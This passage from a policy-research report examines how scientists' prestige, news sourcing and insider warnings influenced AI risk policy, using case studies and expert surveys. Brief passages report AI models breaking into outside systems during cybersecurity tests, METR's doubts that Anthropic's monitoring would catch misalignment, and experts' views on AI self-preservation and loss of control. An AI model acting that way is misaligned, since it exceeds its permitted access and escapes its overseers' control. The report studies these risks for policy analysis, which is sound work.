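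The table leaves the journalists out of those figures and adds an earlier British count from Brennen and Nielsen, *An Industry-Led Debate*.

| Count | Coverage | From business | From science or universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen | Six British outlets, 2018 | 33% | 17% |
| Zai and colleagues | Eight papers in four countries, 2020–22 | 36% | 31% |
| Lüders and colleagues | Ten German papers and magazines, 2022–24 | 30% | 30% |
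| Barakat | The New York Times, early 2024 | 67% | Part of the remaining 33% |

The New York Times stands out for how often it quotes company staff. Part of the reason may be distance. OpenAI and Google are American companies whose staff an American reporter can easily reach, while a German reporter who needs someone to explain ChatGPT may find a local professor first. This is only a guess, and the researchers also counted differently. If the guess is right, American officials will see more company staff in the news than German officials will, whatever journalists in either country think of companies.

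### Whether company sources make the news rosier

Reporters' heavy reliance on companies might lead them to repeat the companies' enthusiasm. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, tested this on 208 articles that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. They recorded whether each article mainly stressed AI's benefits or its drawbacks, and whether the people it cited had a stake in the product under discussion, as a university researcher does when describing a system they are developing.

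| Who the article cited | Articles | Mainly about benefits | Mainly about costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake, and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only people without a stake, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |
| All articles | 208 | 46% | 37% |

Articles were unusually positive only when they cited no one but developers or vendors. When they also cited someone else, the share of mainly positive articles was the same as in the whole sample. Some reporters supplied the criticism themselves. Among articles that cited only people with a stake, 38% of those in The New York Times stressed drawbacks, compared with 7% in The Wall Street Journal.

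The type of story can determine both whom a reporter quotes and how the article sounds, so the sources may not have caused the tone. A reporter covering a product launch calls the company, while one covering a scandal calls the person who was fired. This probably explains why articles citing former employees of technology companies, such as Timnit Gebru, who had led work on AI ethics at Google, were mostly about AI's drawbacks.

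Vicsek and colleagues found more language about AI's disappointments than hype. The hype they did find was often confined to a sentence or two connected with someone developing the product. This complicates the common complaint that news organisations inflate the industry's claims, which Rasmus Nielsen makes in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* after reviewing research from several countries. But the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of leading American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers between 2020 and 2023 that found them more critical than people had assumed.

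The two views are compatible if elite papers are more sceptical than other outlets. In the analysis for the European Parliament, which covered far more outlets, fewer than 30% of mainstream articles were negative, and many of the positive headlines were about investment and prizes for start-ups. An official who reads The Washington Post may therefore see more sceptical coverage of AI than one who relies on business news.

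Industry sources aren't always reassuring either. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) collects public warnings by the heads of AI companies, including Amodei's statement to Congress that AI could make it possible to create biological weapons within two or three years. The articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied predate these warnings, and very few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Today, a reporter who quotes more company leaders might well write more about catastrophe.

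### Why reporters return to the same people

Reporters have practical reasons for using the same experts repeatedly. A new source takes time to find and may turn out to be dull or hard to follow. One British technology journalist told the Reuters Institute that reporters, particularly in broadcasting, tend to stick for too long with someone who has "a plausible manner". Another said their outlet had begun to track the gender of its sources because "you always end up going back to certain people".

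Press offices make some sources easier to use than others. Some of the journalists strongly denied writing stories from press releases, but others said they did so regularly. University press offices have become more professional, though many still can't match those of big companies. A small charity that studies welfare algorithms may have no press officer.

Some reporters don't speak to the experts they quote. A tabloid journalist described rewriting articles using information someone else had gathered, and admitted that this was close to stealing. One interview can therefore appear in several newspapers. An official who sees the same professor's warning in four papers may be seeing one newsroom's choice of expert, which the other three copied.

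A few reporters also write much of the coverage. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites a study of 3,098 articles from four British and American outlets, more than 200 of which were by one journalist, Cade Metz. A scientist Metz trusts is much more likely to become a public authority on AI than an equally good one he has never met.

Alarming stories also draw online traffic. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* quotes a journalist who said that a Guardian article on worst-case scenarios for AI had attracted five times as many readers as its companion on best cases. Freethink's article is critical of such coverage, and one pair of articles is weak evidence. But some journalists at tabloids and online outlets told the Reuters Institute that they had traffic targets, which give reporters a reason to quote someone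 who predicts extinction in one short sentence.

Even when reporters are careful and honest, these habits favour people who reply quickly, are clear and are already known. Such people aren't necessarily the most reliable on a particular danger. Merton's cumulative advantage applies here too, since each quotation makes the next one more likely.

### Hinton before and after the Nobel Prize

Fame, scholarly standing and employer are hard to separate in Hinton's case. When he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, The New York Times called him "the Godfather of A.I." *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints the article, which also mentioned his breakthrough at the University of Toronto and his decade at Google. The nickname conveyed fame, the breakthrough was evidence that he understood neural networks, and his time at Google suggested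 that he had seen how a large company develops AI. Any of these could have impressed a senator who read the article, and a count of Hinton's news appearances couldn't show which did.

In October 2024 Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for work that helped make modern machine learning possible. Even readers with no interest in computing recognise the prize. But it honoured old research, and Hinton knew no more about the chance of losing control of AI after winning it than before. If reporters began to quote him more on that danger afterwards, they were probably responding to his prestige.

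To measure the effect of Hinton's Nobel Prize, researchers could count how often stories about severe AI risk quoted him in the year before it and the year after, and do the same for Bengio. The two men had shared the Turing Award and were giving similar warnings, but Bengio didn't receive a Nobel. If only Hinton's count rose, that would be good evidence that the prize brought him more press attention. The comparison would be slightly imperfect because the first full International AI Safety Report came out under Bengio's name in January 2025 and brought him publicity too.

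There seems to be no published count from 2025 or 2026 of whom the news quotes on severe AI risk in particular. Some studies, such as *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), examine which risks the news covers. Horvathova's 2024 master's dissertation, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, tried to identify who promotes the idea of an existential threat in British news, but it relied on close reading of selected articles, which can't show how common each voice is.

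A German project by Matthias Kast and Martin Bürger may come closer. It is examining which speakers appear alongside which kinds of risk in about 3,800 newspaper articles, according to a conference report on snurb.info (2026). People classified 460 of the articles, and a language model then classified the rest. The sample ends in July 2024, three months before Hinton's prize.

The nearest result so far comes from Zai and colleagues, who found that articles presenting AI as either humanity's saviour or its doom tended to feature scientists. The link appeared both when people read the articles and when software analysed them. But the finding combines the most hopeful claims with the most frightening ones, so it can't show that scientists are the main source of warnings.

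### From quotation to decision

None of these counts measures how quotations affect officials. Vicsek and colleagues cite research suggesting that elite newspapers can affect decision-makers' judgments, but they point out that influence runs both ways. Politicians also create news about experts. Hinton was in the press in September 2026 partly because Sanders had invited him to brief senators, so that coverage can't explain the invitation.

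Politicians sometimes repeat public warnings. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, mention a speech to the European Parliament that echoed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI. The speaker clearly knew about the warning, perhaps from an adviser, but that doesn't mean she would change a law because of it.

Committee staff could supply some of the missing evidence by recording where they first came across each witness. Researchers could also compare the date a newspaper first quoted someone on AI risk with the date a committee first invited them. If quotations usually came first, that would be consistent with staff finding witnesses in the news, although a private briefing could have led to both.

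Accidents of timing would allow a stronger test. Some warnings about AI come out on quiet news days and get wide coverage, while others come out during an election or a war and get almost none. If a warning's quality is unrelated to the day's other news, the two groups should be about equally sound. Researchers could then check which warnings officials mention in speeches, hearings and bills over the following months. They could also check whether a busy news day hurts a Nobel laureate's warning less than an unknown researcher's, since the laureate may be able to reach officials without press coverage.

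## Cases traced from the first claim to the policy response

Following one warning from when it was made to what officials did next is more informative than counting quotations, which can't show that any quotation led to a decision. This means asking what the claim was, who made it, what evidence outsiders could check, who acted, and what else could explain the response. Warnings that governments didn't act on are as useful to study as those they did, because studying only warnings that led to action would make every credential look powerful.

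### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs wouldn't agree quickly. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk signed the letter, and more than 30,000 other people eventually did too.

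Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories wanted the world to treat the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity as a priority, much as it treats nuclear war and pandemics. Bengio and Russell signed again, joined this time by Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Officials could check little in either document. The pause letter had footnotes, but some of the researchers it cited, including Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, objected that it distracted people from the harm AI was already doing. The one-sentence statement contained no argument, so its value as evidence came entirely from its signatories.

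Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said within days that his government was looking at the statement very carefully. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament that September. Sunak read it out in a speech in October, shortly before he hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

The pause letter did much worse. No leading lab stopped training, and no government ordered one to. But a group of European Parliament members working on the EU's AI Act responded to the letter in April by calling for a world summit on AI.

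Several of the most eminent scientists signed both documents, so their prestige can't explain why politicians embraced one and not the other. A better explanation is that endorsing the statement was easier than imposing a pause. Quoting a sentence about priorities committed Sunak to nothing in particular, and he told the same audience that the danger wasn't something to lose sleep over. A pause would have meant ordering rich companies to stop work while their foreign competitors continued. The heads of the leading labs may also have made a difference, since they signed only the statement. But they had much the same reason as politicians to prefer it, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

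Sunak's government had already promised £100 million for an AI taskforce in April, and Sunak had met the heads of the same three labs six days before the statement came out. He may have used the statement to justify a policy he had already chosen. Even if he did, the scientists' names would have helped him, because a prime minister who talks about human extinction without scientists behind him could easily sound like a crank.

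### California's veto and the law that followed

In California, the eminent scientists disagreed about SB 1047, a bill State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, described it as arguably the strictest AI regulation in the country and counted ten major revisions before it passed. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state could have sued them over disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

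Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill. Its opponents included Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's main AI research team, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose database of labelled images had helped start the modern boom in AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also opposed it. He had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, so that year's winners were split two to one in favour. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic obtained some amendments and then wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

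Nobody could check the main forecast, that future models might cause a catastrophe, but claims about the bill itself were much easier to check. For example, some investors warned that developers could go to prison. An early version did require developers to certify their safety measures under penalty of perjury, but legislators removed that provision in August.

Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House, cited Li when she announced her opposition to the bill, and described Li as the person regarded as California's top AI academic. This is an unusually clear record of a politician using a scientist's standing in an argument. But Pelosi represented San Francisco, where many AI companies have their offices, and could have opposed the bill without Li's help. She also had several famous scientists to choose from and cited one who agreed with her.

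Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, when a smaller model in a sensitive setting might be more dangerous. The same day, he announced that Li would help the state develop better rules, along with Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their working group's June 2025 report took no position on any bill, but recommended that developers disclose their safety practices, that the state protect whistleblowers, and that companies report dangerous incidents.

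Wiener put much of this into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state.

The two bills had the same sponsor, the same governor and much the same threat models, but Wiener dropped from the second bill the compulsory audits, the shutdown requirement and the special power to sue over disasters. Those were most of what the companies had fought, and Anthropic endorsed the new bill. If the working group's prestige had been what convinced Newsom, Wiener could have brought back the old bill with the group's blessing. The US Senate had also voted 99 to 1 that July to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, which left California free to act.

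The group probably still helped by giving Governor Newsom, who had vetoed one AI safety bill, a respectable reason to sign another. His choice of Li, who had just argued against the bill he was vetoing, fits the suspicion that politicians pick experts who agree with them. But she and her colleagues didn't give the bill's opponents everything they wanted. They accepted in their report that advanced AI could cause severe harm and that companies should not be the only judges of its safety.

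### The insiders' warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. By the next evening the post had more than 115 million views, according to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026).

Several people still at Anthropic agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its Alignment Science team, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He also wrote that the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026; Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). Samuel Marks, another researcher there, thought extinction could come in the next few years.

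These statements deserve different amounts of trust. Coxon was mostly describing what his colleagues believed, and three years at OpenAI and Anthropic made him a good witness to that. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan was about his own field, and it embarrassed his employer. But neither man had any special way to measure the probability of extinction. Coxon had also spent only four months at Anthropic, and he told Mills that he hadn't seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He worried that the pressure to race would eventually make companies cut corners.

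More famous people than Coxon had been saying the same thing for years, so if the speaker's prestige had been the main factor, Congress should have reacted with alarm long before it heard of Coxon. Axios lists estimates of the chance of extinction from Hinton (10% to 20%) and Musk (as high as 20%). Dario Amodei had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Only a week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that nobody was prepared for the consequences of a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence, according to The Washington Times (2026).

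### How Congress explained its alarm

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action (Solender, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, wrote that Washington needed to "wake up". Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session of Congress, and Senator Ted Cruz pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks" (Reuters, *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules*, 2026).

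In the remarks that reporters collected, few members explained why these particular researchers had convinced them, and those who gave reasons often mentioned something other than the researchers. Representative Greg Landsman said that everyone, "including the industry", wanted regulation. Representative Ted Lieu talked about agents that "go rogue" and the need to be able to turn them off. The Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, focused much more on ordinary national security than on human extinction. He asked for a classified briefing on frontier AI testing, China's access to chips, and cyberattacks on American infrastructure, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026).

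One senior House Democrat trusted Coxon less because of what he predicted. "I think he's wrong," the member told Solender anonymously, adding that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The same member supported a special committee on AI because its staff could do the learning. This case suggests that an insider's credential can get a legislator's attention without making an extreme forecast believable.

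The break-in at Hugging Face that July is the strongest rival explanation for the alarm. Five weeks before Coxon resigned, *AI's manifesto war* (Axios, 2026) described how OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Coxon told Mills that the recent incidents made the danger evident. A coalition letter to senators on 16 September, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), based its argument on the incidents and the whistleblowers "taken together".

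Neither the break-ins nor Coxon's resignation seems to have been enough alone to cause the alarm in Congress. The break-ins became public in July, but most of the alarm came in September. Researchers had resigned from Google over safety without causing a similar reaction. Perhaps the break-ins made Coxon's warning easier to believe, and his resignation gave people a reason to reconsider the break-ins. He had also given up his Anthropic shares two months before they vested, which made it harder to dismiss him as a salesman, although he kept his shares in OpenAI.

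Some people suspected salesmanship anyway. Anthropic was a few weeks from selling its shares to the public, and Axios noted that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Amodei published an essay that Saturday urging companies to slow down, and Altman and Musk agreed within hours. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) argued in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that the labs might want a slowdown because they were spending money so fast. This might explain why chief executives agreed with Amodei, but it hardly explains why Coxon gave up his shares.

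Americans had also become unhappy about AI's effects on jobs and electricity bills before September, when an election was eight weeks away. In April The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a campaign by some safety advocates to convince the public that superintelligent AI could end civilisation, which included a viral video with Bernie Sanders. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% distrusted the leaders of AI companies. That distrust may have helped Coxon, who had inside knowledge of a lab but was not one of its leaders.

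### What Washington did

Some of the legislation that followed was probably in progress before Coxon resigned. Two days after his post, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill the following week, and senators rarely negotiate a bipartisan bill in two days. According to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026), OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic and safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself.

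Congress enacted none of the proposals that autumn. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, John Kennedy had a bill for an AI "kill switch", Josh Hawley had a safety bill, and Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of the three. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, warned that emergency regulation would lose the race with China, and President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

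Trump's administration then did more than Congress. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that in October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence. By early December the White House had given frontier developers until the end of the year to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They also describe three serious bills before Congress, each of which would let the government block dangerous models.

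The most concrete federal response came from the Trump administration, although Trump had dismissed the warnings. He may have changed his mind privately, or his officials may have been responding to the break-ins. The government had also introduced a voluntary security review for advanced models in early August, a month before Coxon resigned, so at least some of the federal activity didn't start with him.

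### Evidence that only the companies hold

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to the findings. Publishing the details might have helped attackers, but without them outsiders had to trust most of what the companies said.

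The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after the disclosures, according to Hashim and colleagues. The New York Times also reported that the agency had asked the companies to pause their cryptography research. This is the quickest official response in any of these cases. The names of two leading labs probably helped get the findings read, but the agency also employs many of the country's best cryptographers, who could judge the mathematics themselves. An ordinary legislator who hears a warning about loss of control has no comparable experts on staff.

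The agency also had other reasons to want new standards. It had been pushing since 2022 to replace older encryption, because future quantum computers might break it. For everyone without access to the findings, the agency's reaction is the main evidence that the findings are serious. It is fairly good evidence, though some cryptographers remember that the agency once promoted a random number generator that many of them believe contained a secret back door.

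Anthropic's risk report shows what outsiders can learn when a company lets someone check its evidence. The company claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals that nobody intended. Officials would have accepted this claim if they trusted Anthropic and ignored it if they thought the company was protecting its sales.

METR, the evaluation group that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, published a review of the claim in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mostly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do so much harm, and much less because of the company's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public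 version also made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

This is much more useful to an official than a simple endorsement, because if the risk is low due to the models' limits, the reassurance no longer holds once the models improve. METR's agreement also has some credibility because METR was so willing to criticise the report. Still, METR could see the withheld examples only because Anthropic showed them, and it has hired from frontier labs, so it isn't a complete outsider.

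Outside checks also depend on staff who feel free to talk. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers. One told reporters that a complaint against him concerned how he had communicated with METR. Hashim and Irwin quote one of the three as believing that they were fired for "prioritizing safety". OpenAI says that they broke its rules on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns.

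There seems to be no record of an official acting on METR's review. A few weeks later, the White House told developers to hire outside auditors, but the coalition that wrote to senators in September had already asked for mandatory independent audits, so the idea could have reached Washington without METR's review.

### The withdrawn ransomware paper

In April 2025, a research group at MIT's Sloan business school and the company Safe Security published a working paper on ransomware, the software criminals use to lock an organisation's files until it pays. The researchers examined about 2,800 attacks and concluded that AI was behind roughly 80% of them. MIT Sloan repeated the figure on its website.

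The claim had a famous university's name, a precise number and an alarming conclusion. A company that sells software for managing cyber risk co-wrote the paper and stood to benefit from the alarm. But ransomware gangs leave a lot of evidence, and investigators knew how most of the attacks had worked. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that the paper said almost every major gang was using AI and gave no good evidence for it. The paper even included Emotet, once-notorious malware from well before the current AI boom.

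By early November 2025 MIT Sloan had taken the paper down, without formally retracting it, and posted a notice that its authors were revising it in response to reviews. No bill or government report seems to have relied on the figure, though it was available for about six months and an aide could have put it in a briefing without leaving a public trace. The case therefore shows that MIT's name could help spread a bad statistic, but not that it misled policymakers.

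Specialists caught the mistake because they could compare the claim with their own records of attacks. They could not have checked an estimate of the chance of AI escaping human control by 2035 in this way, so a paper making that estimate might have stayed on the website.

### How party limits what a credential can do

How much weight a credential carries also depends on the legislator's political party. Between December 2021 and early 2022, Schiff asked state legislators to rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to them about AI. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, by one standard deviation. Democrats ranked the federal government and international bodies higher than Republicans did.

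The survey treated academics and think tanks as one group, which came closest to being well regarded by both parties. On AI in general, Democrats ranked the group second on average and Republicans ranked it third. Both parties ranked it second on AI's ethical and social effects and third on security and economic competition. A frontier lab's name should therefore help a warning more in a Republican office, while a university's name should help about equally in either party's offices, provided that the expert addresses a specific question rather than AI in general.

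Schiff found some support for this in two Colorado bills. In 2021 the state debated rules on how insurers use AI. Insurance associations testified on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other. No academics took part, and the vote split along party lines. The next year, six academics supported a bill restricting facial recognition by police and schools, and more Republicans voted for it. But the second bill also faced much weaker opposition. Only two witnesses spoke against it, and one was from Clearview AI, a young company with little experience of lobbying.

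Whether the parties divide seems to depend more on which AI risk is being discussed than on who raises it. In the same survey, 73% of legislators thought AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, with little difference between the parties. Agreement weakened when a debate turned to race. In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties voted to make employers tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed making employers report applicants' race if they relied on AI to choose whom to interview. An eminent professor testifying about hiring in 2021 would have had to overcome that division.

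Only 129 legislators, about 2% of those contacted, took part in the survey, and they all answered before ChatGPT existed. The survey's ranking of whom to listen to also doesn't measure whom legislators believe.

By September 2026, ties to effective altruism had become a liability with the Trump administration. Many people who work on AI safety have ties to the movement, which is behind much of the field's funding. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) collected attacks on it by Trump's officials, including a Pentagon post that read "Americanism, not effective altruism". These officials were using the speakers' associations to discredit the risk claim, the reverse of credibility transfer. Two Oxford philosophers founded the movement, so an Oxford philosopher's endorsement might now make some officials take a warning less seriously.

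The attacks didn't clearly persuade the public. A later Politico poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Politicians didn't divide neatly by party either. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reported that Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, both appeared at a Washington summit on AI that month. Conservative campaigners had also found a way to avoid being dismissed for having the wrong affiliation. *From effective altruists to MAGA* (Washington Examiner, 2026) described Humans First, a group led by the longtime Trump supporter Amy Kremer, and asked whether effective altruists had launched the movement behind it. If they had, they understood that some Republicans would be more receptive to the message from Kremer than from a philosopher.

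### What the cases can prove

| Case and claim | Who made it | What outsiders could check | Who acted | What else could explain the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023: stop training for six months | Bengio, Russell, Musk and others | Very little | No lab or government paused | The cost of stopping, and fear of competitors |
| Extinction statement, 2023: make the risk a global priority | Many of the same scientists, plus heads of labs | Only who had signed | Sunak and von der Leyen quoted it | British plans already under way |
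| SB 1047, 2024: make developers prevent catastrophes | Famous scientists on both sides | The bill's text, but not the forecasts | Newsom vetoed it | Opposition from companies, and objections to the bill's design |
| Working group and SB 53, 2025: make developers disclose risks | Experts whom Newsom chose | The group's report and the bill's text | Newsom signed it | A weaker bill and less resistance |
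| Insiders' warnings, 2026: AI could kill everyone | Coxon, Hubinger and Marks | The break-ins, but not the probabilities | Many in Congress called for laws; the White House set a deadline for hiring auditors | The break-ins, the election and bills in progress |
| Cryptography, 2026: models found serious weaknesses | Anthropic and OpenAI | Almost nothing in public | The NSA urged new standards | The NSA's own expertise and earlier plans |
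| Anthropic's risk report, 2026: the risk is low | Anthropic, with METR's partial agreement | The public version; METR saw more | No official, as far as is known | Nothing to explain |
| Ransomware paper, 2025: AI is behind 80% of attacks | MIT Sloan and Safe Security | Records of the attacks | MIT Sloan withdrew it; no known official use | Specialists' criticism |

Case tracing is good at ruling out explanations. Sunak's £100 million for AI can't have been a response to a statement that came out a month later. The pause letter's failure is enough to refute the idea that governments do whatever eminent scientists ask. In the cases where officials did act, either the action required little of them, as when Sunak quoted a sentence, or something besides the famous name also favored acting.

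It is much harder to show that a well-known name was necessary. Nobody knows what Congress would have done if Coxon had resigned from an obscure start-up, or if he had left Anthropic in a summer without break-ins. We also know about these cases because well-known people or institutions were involved, so we can't tell from them how many sound warnings from unknown researchers had no effect.

An internal government email in which an aide explains why a warning should go to the minister would be better evidence than anything the minister says in public. Britain normally transfers government papers to its National Archives after 20 years, so historians may be able to read some of those from the Bletchley summit in the 2040s.

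## Comparisons of expert risk rankings with news and policy attention

To test whether governments as a whole are paying attention to the wrong dangers, which case studies can't show, researchers can ask a broad panel of experts which AI risks are worst and compare their answers with what laws and newspapers cover. If prestige distorts policy, laws and policies should differ from the experts' answers by favouring the dangers that prestigious institutions emphasise. Three recent studies allow a rough comparison because they all use categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts risks from dozens of earlier frameworks into 24 types and seven broad groups.

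### What 272 experts ranked highest

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which panellists answer the same questions several times and read one another's anonymous answers between rounds. A panellist reading a comment about AI weapons couldn't tell whether it came from a Harvard professor or an unknown consultant, so famous names had little chance to sway the group.

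The researchers recruited panellists through direct invitations, referrals, a public form and professional networks. Each panellist needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. Of the 826 people invited directly or through a referral, 163 took part. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

For each risk they knew about, panellists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. These were the five most severe risks if governments and companies took no new measures:

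| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competition that leads developers or states to release unsafe AI | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| People using AI for cyberattacks or weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
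| AI spreading false information by accident | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The averages are so close that the order of these five means very little. People relying on AI too much or using it unsafely ranked 20th, near the bottom. But the panel gave even the lowest-ranked risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, including in a scenario where governments and companies took cost-effective precautions.

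Loss of control is harder to rank. The nearest category, AI pursuing its own goals, wasn't among the top five risks for average severity. But the panel gave it about a 17% chance of catastrophe, higher than for false information, which was in the top five. A minister who wants to prevent the worst outcomes would therefore rank it higher than one who wants to reduce average harm.

Saeri and colleagues also asked every panellist, whatever their specialty, to choose the three risks that worried them most. Cyberattacks and weapons came first, with only 27% of panellists choosing them. Concentration of power came second with 24%, and overreliance on AI rose to eighth. When rating severity, panellists disagreed most about how likely a catastrophe was, particularly for risks with no historical record, such as AI pursuing its own goals. An official who heard only the panel's average would miss this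 disagreement.

The probabilities may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than people with good forecasting records do, and that worried experts may have been more willing to take part. If these biases raised the estimates for all 24 risks equally, the ranking would still be correct even though the percentages were too high.

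### Whether the panel shares the bias

The panel would be a poor check on prestige if prestigious institutions dominated it. Saeri and colleagues' report has 183 co-authors from outside the core research team, mostly panellists. Sixteen of them list MIT as an affiliation, which is unsurprising because several of the study's organisers work there. Nine list Oxford, six Harvard and five Berkeley, so these four universities account for about a fifth of the group. About 40 describe themselves as independent.

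The panel was less diverse in region and expertise. Among panellists who gave a region, 79% were in North America or Europe and only two people were in Africa. About 46% of the panel claimed expertise in AI pursuing its own goals, compared with 37% for discrimination, 24% for inequality and jobs, and 12.5% for environmental harm.

Panellists rated the severity only of risks they said they understood, so the many specialists in loss of control couldn't outvote the few in environmental harm. But this also meant that people who had chosen to study a danger judged how severe it was. Goldman warned that a whole field may exaggerate its evidence. If some fields do this more than others, the risks they study will rank too high.

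Researchers could check for a bias towards elite institutions by comparing the ratings of panellists from famous universities with those of the other panellists. If the two groups agreed, the panel would be a more convincing benchmark. Saeri and colleagues collected the answers anonymously, so they would probably have to make this comparison themselves.

### Why AI experts disagree about catastrophe

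A panel's average also depends on which kinds of expert it includes. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, mostly academics. Asked to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. A panel with more safety researchers would probably rank loss of control higher.

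Field found that expert opinions on AI formed two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could always switch them off. Others saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The clusters weren't completely opposed, since 77% of respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. However, 43% thought people overstated those risks, so some respondents must have believed both.

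Many respondents didn't know the ideas behind the warnings. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the theory that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew less about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than humans, were more likely to think we could always turn off a misbehaving AI (41%, compared with 15% of those who knew about it).

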